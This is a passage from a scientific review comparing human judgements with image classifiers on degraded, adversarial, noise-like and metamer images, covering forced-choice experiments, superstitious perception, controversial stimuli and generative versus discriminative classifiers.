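Experiments with heavily degraded photographs come close to testing whether people spread their choices evenly. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle. They were told to pick the category that the image resembled best and to guess if unsure. They failed to answer in only 1.2% of trials.

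Geirhos and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread across 16 categories, with a maximum of 4 bits. With strong noise, two of the three networks called nearly every image a bottle, so the entropy of their answers fell close to 0 bits.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of image distortion and 82,880 human trials. As the images became harder to recognise, people's answers stayed roughly evenly spread over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few categories, which varied with the kind of distortion.

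This supports the assumption about choices only indirectly, because every photograph contained an object and all 16 categories were equally common. The entropy also pools answers to many images, so it does not show whether people would agree about a single meaningless image.

A low entropy also doesn't mean that a network was confident. If a network always gave "bottle" a probability of 7% and every other category 6.2%, it would answer "bottle" every time. Its answers would have an entropy of 0 bits even though its probabilities were almost uniform. Drawing each answer at random from a flattened softmax would spread a network's answers more evenly across the categories, but Geirhos and colleagues found that this sharply reduced its accuracy.

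### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved. The images contain no recognisable object, but AlexNet had labelled them as objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel. For each experiment, Zhou and Firestone recruited about 200 people online, told them that a machine had named the images, and asked them to guess the names it had given.

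In the simplest version, participants chose between AlexNet's label for an image and a random label from one of the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A harder version replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice. For a round golden blob, the options were "bagel" and "pretzel", so participants could not identify AlexNet's first choice from colour alone.

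Two further groups saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed which label the machine had chosen. The other was not told about a machine and picked a label to answer the question "What is this?" A last group saw eight images that looked like coloured television static. These participants were given a label, such as "robin", next to five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched it best.

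Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants and how many images showed agreement above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the machine. The table gives both sets of figures.

| Task | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
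|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Find the matching static image among 8 | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 labels, random guessing matches the machine on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more images as above chance, and half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. The real figures of 88% and 90% are well above that, but none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on half of the images.

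The number of labels also matters. Suppose people recognise the machine's object in a fixed share of the images and guess blindly on the rest. Agreement of 74% with two labels would mean they recognise it in 48% of the images, while agreement of 10% with 48 labels would mean 8%. The images were the same, so a fixed rate of recognition with blind guessing cannot explain both results. With only two labels, people can often rule one out. For example, they may choose "bagel" for a golden blob that doesn't look much like a bagel because it looks even less like a pinwheel.

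People's agreement with AlexNet varied greatly between images. One image that AlexNet called a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence, and another that it called a computer keyboard has repeating rectangles. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. For most images, people's answers were spread fairly evenly over the 48 labels, and for at least three quarters of the images, the most popular human answer was not AlexNet's.

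These distributions are fairly flat but not uniform. They are more direct evidence for Schott and colleagues' assumption than the faded photographs, because each distribution describes many people's answers to a single strange image. In the version where people guessed the machine's answer, the machine's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance. People's guesses lean towards labels that share a colour or shape with the image.

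### Harder labels and other images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own to test how much the agreement depended on the choice of labels and images. In one, people saw ten of the fooling images with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, agreement was 49.8%, about twice the chance level of 25%. When the wrong labels named things that shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the options for a glowing orange curve were a lighter, a missile, a table lamp and the network's label, volcano. The network had chosen its label from all 1,000 ImageNet classes with more than 99% confidence.

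Changing the images had a similar effect. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved five images for each class, and a separate group of people picked the ones most and least like the class. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and significantly below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both.

Images made to fool digit classifiers are the closest to the case that Schott and colleagues had in mind. When people chose from ten labels, their agreement with the network was only slightly above chance for the patterned images and no different from chance for the noise-like ones. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images to fool ImageNet classifiers. People agreed with the classifiers only at chance level on these, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. In the earlier study,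 agreement had exceeded chance for all eight static images, perhaps because, as Zhou and Firestone noticed, many of them contain a small object-like shape near the centre.

Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people tend to see a resemblance to the machine's label if the altered pattern is visible and the image fools many accurate systems. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images on which ten networks largely agreed. People preferred the networks' label to random ones, as the conjecture predicts. But when the other three labels shared features with the image, agreement with the networks fell below chance.

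Agreement below chance is also evidence that people don't choose uniformly among the labels. If they chose uniformly among four labels, they would match the network a quarter of the time. To match it less often, they must prefer some of the other labels.

Both groups of researchers accept that people can guess above chance, but neither concludes that people see the objects. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants spontaneously recognised most of the images, or could easily have named the machine's classes without some idea of the options. They compare the task to looking at a cloud, which can look like a dog without appearing to be one. None of these experiments let people answer "nothing", so we don't know how many would have.

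The two groups still disagree about what the guesses imply for networks as models of human vision. Zhou and Firestone think the guesses indicate that people and networks can use some of the same features. Dujmović and colleagues reply that features which let people narrow down the options are enough for a network to pick one class in 1,000 with near-certainty. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the separate question of whether people would use the networks' features to categorise things even if they could recognise those features.

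### Letters and faces in pure noise

People often report seeing something in detection experiments, even when they can answer that nothing is there. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed observers unstructured white noise. They firmly believed that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another.

Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, measured how often this happens, using 699 students and noise made of dark blobs. Their procedure built up an expectation and then removed what had justified it:

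1. In 40 easy trials, half of the images contained a clearly visible face or letter under the noise.
2. In 40 harder trials, half contained a face or letter that was barely visible.
3. In the remaining 520 trials, 40 for practice and 480 for the experiment, every image was pure noise. Participants did not know this.

Participants were told to report a target "about half the time" and that they might feel they were guessing but could be quite accurate. They reported faces in 32% and 36% of the pure-noise images in two experiments, and letters in 36% in a third. A few worked out the design and reported no targets, but most said afterwards that they were convinced some images had contained targets.

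In *Seeing Jesus in toast*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2014) found similar rates with the same kind of noise. People who believed that half of the images contained a target reported faces in 34% of the noise images and letters in 38%. The researchers also worked out which patterns of light and dark went with a "yes". The resulting picture resembled a face when people were looking for faces and a letter when they were looking for letters. Accidental patterns in the noise therefore influenced the answers, which were not just random key presses to fill a quota.

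People differ widely in how often they report faces in noise images. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, cite an earlier experiment in which 16 people reported faces in anywhere from 8% to more than 50% of such images. Salge and colleagues suspected that some people say "yes" because the instructions pressure them to, so they gave two groups different instructions. They told 42 people that faces would appear about half the time. They told another 37 to report a face only if they thought they had really seen one, and not to worry about long runs without any.

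There was only weak evidence that the second wording reduced the number of reported faces. The results were 1.7 times as likely if the wording had an effect as if it had none. But both groups had practised on images, half of which contained faces, so the new wording did not remove the expectation of seeing faces.

Many participants in both groups also left trials unanswered. Those who skipped more trials gave fewer "no face" answers, and Salge and colleagues interpret the missing answers as uncertainty. The relation is partly arithmetic, because a skipped trial cannot also be a "no face" answer. Still, people who can only choose between "face" and "no face" have no way to say that they can't tell.

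Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked people to look for a target in white noise either actively or passively. In the passive group, but not the active one, false reports depended on how much the noise happened to resemble the target. A convolutional network behaved more like the passive group. The comparison cannot show whether people or networks make more false reports, because Laflamme and Enns set the network's threshold to match the human rates.

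### Prior belief and weak evidence

An ideal observer who believes the experimenter and follows Bayes' rule would also make false reports in about a third of the trials, so this rate need not mean that anything is wrong with people's eyes or reasoning.

Suppose that the observer gives each image a score s for how face-like it is. Scores for pure noise follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for images with a barely visible face follow the same curve centred on 0.8. The odds that an image contains a face are then

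odds of a face = prior odds × exp(0.8 s − 0.32)

If the observer believes that half of the images contain a face, the prior odds are 1, and a face is the more probable explanation whenever the score exceeds 0.4. 34% of pure-noise images score above 0.4. The next table shows how this percentage changes with the observer's prior belief.

| Believed share of images with a face | Score needed to report one | Faces reported in pure noise |
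|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 34% |
| 25% | 1.77 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 3.15 | 0.08% |

The value of 0.8 was chosen to reproduce the observed rate, so the example illustrates the explanation but does not test it. It does show how much the rate can depend on expectation when the evidence is weak, and how a yes-or-no answer hides uncertainty. For a noise image with an average score of 0, this observer still thinks there is a 42% chance of a face.

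The observer reasons correctly from a false premise, as a generative classifier with a closed list of classes does.

Differences in sensitivity might explain some of the variation between people. If a barely visible face raised the score by 0.4 instead of 0.8, an observer with a prior of 50% would report faces in 42% of pure-noise images. This fits the finding in *You Don't See What I See* that some personality traits are associated with both lower sensitivity to faint images and more false reports. Vivid mental imagery may also contribute. Salge and colleagues found that people who reported more vivid imagery tended to report more faces, although the evidence for this was much weaker in the group with the less suggestive instructions.

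### Faces in everyday objects

People also see faces in clouds, craters and toast without an experimenter telling them to expect one. This is *pareidolia*, the perception of a meaningful pattern in something vague or unrelated. It differs from the reports in noise experiments because people seldom believe the face is real. Someone looking at such a piece of toast could truthfully answer "a face" to "What does this look like?" and "no" to "Is there a face here?" A classifier with one set of class probabilities has the same output for both questions.

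*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* contrasts two explanations for why people see faces in objects. People may actively interpret ambiguous objects as faces, which would require looking straight at them. Or the visual system may detect faces too readily, in which case the illusion should not depend on central vision. The advantage in peripheral vision favours the second explanation. Expectation may then matter less for face-like objects than for noise, because the objects supply stronger evidence of a face, such as two dark spots above a line.

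Experiments with face-detection software in *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) suggest that a vision system's readiness to find faces in objects may come partly from learning to detect animal faces. The project also produced a large annotated collection of photographs of face-like objects. The collection cannot provide a false-alarm rate because it contains only photographs in which someone saw a face.

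*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) uses 4,536 photographs in which people read the faces as human, animal, cartoon-like, alien or none of these. It tests whether vision models answer "human" where people did not, and whether that answer depends on the face-like arrangement or also occurs for other parts of the same photograph.

In other recent research on pareidolia, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) used electrodes inside the brain to compare responses to real faces and face-like objects (*The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*). None of this recent work had people divide 100% among a fixed list of classes, so the literal version of Schott and colleagues' assumption remains untested.

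### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A fooling image only has to produce a confident label. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made images that also had to match the activations a real photograph produced at one stage of a network. They started from white noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The result is a *model metamer* of the photograph.

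If two images produce the same activations at one stage of a network, they also produce the same activations at every later stage, including the output. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched those of the original image far better than the activations of two random photographs match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original.

They then showed the metamers to people, who chose one of 16 categories for each. Metamers from early stages still looked like the original photographs, but those from late stages often looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them fell close to the chance level of 6.25%. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger collections of images, and with networks trained without labels.

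For the late-stage metamers, Feather and colleagues found no reliable structure in people's answers. This is close to what Schott and colleagues assumed about unrecognisable images, at least for choices pooled over many trials. As with the faded photographs, participants had to pick a category, so the result does not show what probability they would have given each category.

Detectors that reuse a classifier's internal features can also miss metamers. A score calculated only from the activations at the matched stage or later, such as the softmax confidence or a distance from the training data, will be almost the same for the metamer as for the photograph. If the detector accepts the photograph, it will normally accept the metamer too, although people recognise nothing in it. A detector that uses the pixels or an earlier stage could still tell the two apart.

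Training a network to resist small adversarial changes made its metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The forced choice probably inflates these scores, because people can score above chance on badly distorted images by picking the least unlikely category.

How well people recognised one network's metamers was closely related to how well other networks recognised them. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences between images that both people and other networks detect. *MAME*, published in 2026, uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

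## Testing the classifiers against human judgements

One way to choose between discriminative and generative classifiers is to test which kind gives answers closer to people's. Ordinary images don't help much. Golan and colleagues compared human ratings of real MNIST digits with the outputs of six discriminative networks, and the correlations all lay between 0.89 and 0.92, because every network recognises nearly every digit. They therefore made *controversial stimuli*, images that two classifiers confidently label differently. People cannot agree with both labels, so each image counts against at least one of the classifiers.

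### Making two classifiers disagree

All the classifiers in the study had sigmoid outputs. For two classifiers A and B and the digits 3 and 7, the score of an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(3|x), 1 − p_A(7|x), p_B(7|x), 1 − p_B(3|x) }

The score is high only if A detects a 3 and no 7 while B detects a 7 and no 3. Suppose A gives 95% to the 3 and 10% to the 7, and B gives 80% to the 7 and 40% to the 3. The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.60. The terms with a minus sign are necessary because sigmoid outputs need not sum to 1, so a classifier can give both digits a high probability. If both classifiers gave 95% to both digits, they would agree completely, yet p_A(3|x) and p_B(7|x) would both be 0.95. The terms with a minus sign would be 0.05, which lowers the score to 0.05.

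Golan and colleagues searched for controversial images by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raised the score. They replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation computed from the logits, which they made sharper in three stages. For the digit classifiers, they estimated the direction by changing pixels and recomputing the score, because one of them, the generative classifier ABS, has no simple formula for the gradient. These changes started at the full range from black to white and shrank to 1/256 of it. If the final score was below 0.85, they tried again from different noise, making up to five attempts. They kept only images that scored at least 0.75.

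Noise is a useful starting point for the search because it does not resemble a digit. Any digit that people recognise in the finished image therefore comes from what the two classifiers respond to.

### Nine digit classifiers and 30 people

The nine digit classifiers form 36 pairs. Golan and colleagues chose 20 controversial images for each pair, 720 in all, and added 100 real test digits. Thirty people used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to rate how probable it was that each digit was present. The ratings did not have to sum to 100%, and people could give 0% to all ten digits, so the experiment is directly relevant to images that contain none of the known classes.

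A classifier's score was the correlation between its outputs and one person's ratings across all 8,200 image-digit pairs, averaged over the 30 people. Because the correlation pools all the images, a classifier scores lower if it detects a digit in an image where people rated every digit at 0%.

| Digit classifier | All images | Controversial images | Real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |
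| The same design, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel's change | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on the total change | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Capsule network, scored by reconstruction error | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
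| Gaussian kernel density | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |

The first six rows are discriminative networks. Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the network. The Gaussian kernel density model is a very simple generative classifier. For each digit, it places a bell curve around every training image of that digit and adds up the curves.

Pairs of discriminative networks detected incompatible digits in patterns that were meaningless to people. The second network detected digits in unrecognisable patterns even though only a fifth of its training images were digits. The rest were digits with scrambled pixels or scrambled spatial frequencies, letters, and patches of photographs, all with a target of zero for every digit.

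When the search paired a discriminative network with ABS, the resulting image almost always showed a recognisable digit, the same one that ABS detected. This is stronger evidence than Schott and colleagues' failed search for fooling images, because this search did make ABS confident, and it did so by producing digits.

Because people's ratings differ, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Golan and colleagues estimated the highest correlation a model could reach, the *noise ceiling*, by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. All nine classifiers fell significantly below it, so none fully explains the human ratings.

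On the real digits, ABS did worse than every discriminative network. Golan and colleagues resampled the images in different proportions and found that ABS came out ahead only when the vast majority were controversial. Such a test set suits the study of images that contain none of the known classes, but it is a poor guide to ordinary recognition.

A classifier can correlate well with human judgements by identifying the digit that people see, or by giving all ten digits low scores when people see none. The 15 pairs of discriminative networks supplied 300 of the 720 controversial images, and many of those 300 looked meaningless, but Golan and colleagues did not report separate correlations for images in which people saw no digit.

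### How much the sigmoid output explains

All the classifiers had sigmoid outputs, so sigmoids alone cannot explain why ABS did best. However, they preserve the information in its scores about absolute fit, which an ordinary softmax would have cancelled. Golan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with softmax outputs, so how much this contributed to ABS's result is unknown.

Sigmoids may also have put some discriminative networks at a disadvantage, because sigmoid outputs depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax training does not determine. But this cannot be the main reason for the poor results, because Golan and colleagues trained the small convolutional network with sigmoids from the start, and it had the lowest correlation of all on controversial images.

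Calibration seems to matter less. Golan and colleagues scaled and shifted each classifier's logits, using the same two numbers for all ten classes, so that its probabilities fit real test digits. When they instead chose the numbers to match the human ratings as closely as possible, the classifiers ranked in a similar order.

Comparing the two versions of the capsule network comes closest to isolating the effect of the type of score, because both use the same trained weights. The ordinary version reads the class from the activity of ten groups of units. The other version uses the network's decoder to rebuild the image once for each digit, and takes the reconstruction errors as the scores. This change raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566. Adding non-digits to the small network's training data raised its correlation on these images from 0.434 to 0.498.

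The Gaussian kernel density model came second on the controversial images, although it relies on little more than the distance in pixels to the training digits. This also suggests that much of the advantage comes from scores that measure how well a digit fits. Generative models supply such scores, but other models can also come closer to human judgements. The network trained adversarially with a limit on the total change does not model images at all, yet it matched the reconstruction version of the capsule network.

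Golan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for ABS's lead. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but ten separate discriminative networks did no better than one. Features from a network trained on ImageNet did not help either, and ABS kept its lead when the searches started from real digits instead of noise.

### Logits that also measure density

ABS does not work well on photographs, so for CIFAR-10 Golan and colleagues used a *joint energy model* (JEM). A JEM is an ordinary classifier network whose logits have a second use. If z_y is the logit of class y for image x, the model defines

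p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities over all images and classes sum to 1. Dividing by the sum over classes gives the usual softmax for p(y|x). The sum itself gives the image likelihood:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(z_y) / Z

Z is a sum over every possible image, so nobody can compute it, but it is the same for all images and cancels when we compare two of them. If all the logits for an image fall by 10, the class probabilities stay the same, but p(x) falls by a factor of about 22,000. A JEM thus uses the overall level of its logits to represent how probable the image is.

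The model has to be trained for the level to have this meaning. The training objective combines the usual classification loss with a term that raises p(x) for real images and lowers it for images the model generates. The model generates an image by starting from noise or an earlier sample and changing it in small steps towards higher p(x), adding some random noise at each step.

The version that Golan and colleagues tested also applied 20 such steps when classifying, to move its internal representation of the input towards higher likelihood. They compared it with six other classifiers, which made 21 pairs. Each of two replications used 420 controversial images, 60 real photographs and 30 people, with new images and people the second time.

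| CIFAR-10 classifier | All images | Controversial images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on each pixel's change | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on the total change | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| Network first trained on ImageNet | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.812 |
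| Same network design as the JEM, trained only on classes | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Gaussian kernel density | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |

The JEM had the highest correlation overall, again below the noise ceiling. On the controversial images alone, its lead over the adversarially trained networks was not significant. It led overall because it did much better than those networks on real photographs, where the network first trained on ImageNet did best. The Gaussian kernel density model, which had been very successful on digits, came last because distance in pixels is a poor indicator of what a photograph shows.

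The JEM's correlation on controversial images was more than twice that of the same network design trained only to classify. This looks like an effect of generative training, but the JEM also had the 20 extra steps towards higher likelihood, which might strengthen a meaningless pattern's faint resemblance to an object. Golan and colleagues did not test the JEM without these steps.

Because of its instructions, this experiment is less informative than the digit experiment about whether people saw no object in an image. In pilot runs, a minority of participants gave 0% to all ten classes for every image that was not a real photograph. Golan and colleagues considered this too conservative. They told later participants that every image contained hints of at least one class, asked them to give at least 25% to any class an image reminded them of, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were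 hard to recognise. Many images made with ordinary discriminative networks appeared to contain no object, but participants no longer had a good reason to say so. The ratings show which classes the images reminded people of when they expected to find one.

### Text-to-image models as classifiers

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested whether generative classifiers label larger photographs the way people do. It used two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and an autoregressive model, Parti. Each model chose the class whose text prompt, such as "A bad photo of a dog", scored best for the image. The paper compared these models with 52 discriminative models from an existing benchmark, some newer discriminative models, and the answers of 90 people in 85,120 trials.

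The benchmark has 17 collections of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or reduced contrast. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Images in one collection combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that name the shape, among answers that name either the shape or the texture. It was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with an average of 96% for people. Most of the discriminative models favoured texture.

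Jaini and colleagues also measured *error consistency*, which is whether a model and a person get the same images right and wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model and a person are each right on 80% of the images. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so we expect them to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Imagen scored 0.31, the highest value for any model at the time. Stable Diffusion scored 0.26 and Parti 0.23, no better than the best discriminative models.

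All 17 collections show objects from the 16 categories, so these results concern recognition under altered conditions. Error consistency could not include a patch of noise, because none of the 16 answers would be right. The images with conflicting shape and texture differ from noise because two classes could fit each one.

Jaini and colleagues did look at pareidolia, such as seeing a face in a rock. When they asked the models to reconstruct such an image with a prompt that named the face, the models put a face in the right place and pose. This shows that the models can fit a face to the rock much as people do. Because the prompt named the face, the test doesn't show whether the models would report a face without the prompt or rate one as absent.

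Jaini and colleagues' failed attempt to use another image generator, Muse, as a classifier is more relevant to images with no candidate class. Its accuracy was close to chance even on clean photographs. For a bottle with the texture of a bear, the labels with the smallest reconstruction errors included "airplane", "car" and "truck". Muse apparently could not generate these objects realistically in that image, so it left the image almost unchanged, and the error was small. If no class fits an image, a method of this kind may choose the label that has the least effect on the reconstruction.

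### Blurred images and similarity judgements

Imagen's similarity to people may come from the low resolution of its input rather than from generative modelling. It received images of 64 by 64 pixels, a size that removes fine detail and therefore much of the texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from images before giving them to OpenCLIP, a discriminative model, without retraining it. They either shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, or blurred them.

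| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 by 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
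| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

With either change, OpenCLIP's errors resembled people's more closely than Imagen's did. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to how the eye and early visual system filter images. People who see a picture for only 200 milliseconds are less sensitive to fine detail, and the best amount of blur roughly matched the measured human sensitivity. Filtering the images with the human sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365.

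Some of the gain in consistency might come from making more errors, because blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level. People get about 28% of these images wrong, so a classifier that gets nearly everything right can share few of their errors. But CLIP with 80 prompts had nearly the same accuracy as the blurred classifier and a consistency of only 0.28, so the blurred classifier must also be getting more of the same images wrong as people do.

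Low resolution does not explain all of Jaini and colleagues' results. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti images of 256 by 256, yet both had a shape bias above 90%. The prompts may explain part of the difference from CLIP, because the generative models used one prompt per class, and CLIP's shape bias was also much higher with one prompt than with 80. A model can also have a high shape bias without making human-like errors. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models use, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

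Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, compared the internal activations of Stable Diffusion with human judgements of similarity. The judgements came from an existing collection of 4.7 million answers, in which people saw pictures of three different objects and picked the odd one out. The model's odd one out was the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. The best layers of three versions of Stable Diffusion agreed with people on 43% to 45% of the triplets. Guessing gives 33%, and because people disagree with each other, the highest possible score is about 67%. Models trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection did about as well.

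This is evidence against the idea that learning to generate images automatically produces human-like representations, but it does not contradict the results on shape bias, since a model can choose labels as people do without arranging its activations in the same way. Neither of these studies used an image without an object, and the odd-one-out task does not involve candidate classes. Wolff and colleagues used the same 17 collections as Jaini and colleagues, so it is unknown whether blurring would also stop a discriminative classifier from detecting objects in meaningless patterns.

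### Changing only the training objective

In most of these comparisons, the generative and discriminative models also differed in design, size and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* by using only joint energy models. For each kind of image, they trained 11 models of the same design and varied only α, the weight on modelling the images. At α = 0 the model learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only to model images. They rescaled the generative part of the objective during training so that neither part would dominate merely because its gradients were larger.

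They then compared the models with people on six existing benchmarks.

| What people judged | Best α | Result for the best JEM | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two distorted patches is closer to the original, and whether a distortion is visible | 0.6 | Highest score on the choice; 57.5% precision on visibility, against 58.4% for the best other network | 83% agreement on the choice |
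| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 | Higher correlation than earlier generative and discriminative models | None measured |
| The class of CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 50 answers each | 0.8 | Probabilities closest to the spread of answers | Cross-entropy of 0.55 nats between groups of people |
| The class of altered photographs | 0.5 to 0.6 | Errors more like people's than at either extreme | Error consistency of about 0.39 |
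| The class of images with conflicting shape and texture | 0.5 to 0.6 | Shape bias close to 70% | About 96% |
| Which parts of a photograph help to identify the object | 0.3 | Closest match to the parts people marked | 1, by definition |

None of the six best values of α was 0 or 1. This is weak evidence on its own, because it would happen about 30% of the time even if α made no difference and chance picked the best of the 11 settings each time. The individual results are stronger evidence. On gloss, for example, models with α near 0.5 were best or nearly best at each of four representation sizes. An earlier comparison between models of different designs had favoured a generative model for gloss, but with the design held constant, the purely discriminative model did better than the purely generative one.

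The model at α = 1 is also at a disadvantage because it is trained only on p(x). It never learns which label belongs to which image, so it cannot do well on a benchmark that requires labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues excluded it from part of their analysis of shape bias for this reason. They found that shape bias kept rising with α among the other models, and the best setting lies in the middle because their measure also takes accuracy into account. The evidence that some generative training helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that too much of it hurts.

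Hybrid training did not make the classifiers match human judgements either. On altered photographs, the errors of Imagen and Stable Diffusion were still more like people's than those of any joint energy model, probably in part because Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained on far more images.

No benchmark in this study showed people images containing none of the candidate classes and asked whether an object was present. The patches and glossy surfaces show no objects to name, but people were asked other questions about them. The CIFAR-10 photographs are the closest case, because people disagreed about some of them. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a high α worked best there because people hesitate over unusual images, and p(x) captures how unusual an image is. They call this explanation post hoc. A direct test would compare p(x) from each of the 11 models with people's ratings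 of whether any of the candidate classes is present.

### Discriminative, generative and hybrid accounts of vision

Researchers make these comparisons partly to learn how human vision works. Peters and colleagues describe a discriminative account, in which the visual system transforms the image in stages, mostly in one direction, until it has the information that matters for behaviour. This requires limited computation and suits fast recognition. Discriminative networks closely match people on ordinary images, which fits the account. The design of the benchmark with 17 collections also favours such processing, because the noise pattern shown after each image limits feedback in the brain.

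The generative account goes back to the 19th-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that people perceive whatever would have to be present to produce the impression on their senses. In this account, the brain has a model of how objects cause images and uses it to evaluate possible explanations of what it sees. ABS is a small-scale version of this idea. Golan and colleagues take the success of ABS and the JEM as a sign that human recognition may include elements of generative inference. People also report seeing faces and letters in pure noise, which fits this account.

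Peters and colleagues come in roughly equal numbers from the two traditions, and they expect the brain's method to lie somewhere between them. A fast discriminative pass may be enough for easy images, while generative inference may contribute more when an image is ambiguous, degraded or partly hidden. Chang Ortega and colleagues' results fit a hybrid account, but they concern how a model learns. After hybrid training, a JEM can still compute its class probabilities in a single pass, with the same softmax as any discriminative classifier.

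A classifier's agreement with human judgements is weak evidence about how the brain reaches them. Peters and colleagues point out that a large enough one-way network could, in principle, approximate inference in a generative model as closely as desired, and that discriminative models can also contain feedback.

The accounts are especially hard to tell apart using images that contain none of the known classes. If the brain has something like a separate detector for each digit, a patch of noise may leave all ten inactive. If it compares explanations, it can also consider "static", which explains the noise far better than any digit does. In both cases a person would rate every digit near 0%, which the digit experiment allowed participants to do.
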